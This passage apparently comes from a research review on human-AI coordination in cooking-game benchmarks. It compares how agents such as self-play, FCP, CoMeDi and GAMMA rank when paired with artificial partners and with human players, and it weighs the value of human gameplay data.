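The agent that does best in tests with artificial partners usually also does best in tests with people. In the 2019 study, the agent trained with a human model beat self-play in both kinds of test. FCP, MEP and the cooperator from Zhang and colleagues each came first with a human proxy and then with people. Including less skilled partners in FCP also helped in both kinds of test.

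Results with artificial partners agree with results with people partly because of how researchers choose agents for human studies. Human games are expensive, so Strouse and colleagues used artificial partners to decide which agents to try with people. An agent that did badly with the artificial partners but would have done well with people had little chance of reaching a human study.

Tests with artificial partners are less reliable at predicting how agents rank with people below first place. In the CoMeDi study, self-play came second with both artificial partners in both layouts, but with people it came third in Cramped Room and last in Coordination Ring. A designer choosing among the agents other than CoMeDi would have picked self-play based on the artificial tests, although people did better with the cooperator trained without mixed-play. One likely reason is that both artificial partners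 were also trained with reinforcement learning, so they may have shared efficient habits with the self-play agent that people lack.

Results from studies with human players differ on the value of human recordings. FCP beat an agent trained with a human model, while Liang and colleagues got better results from human data than from simulated pools. They used a more complex kitchen and a larger set of recordings, which may explain the difference. Their generative method, GAMMA, also improved play with people when applied to the simulated pools, so its gains did not come only from human recordings.
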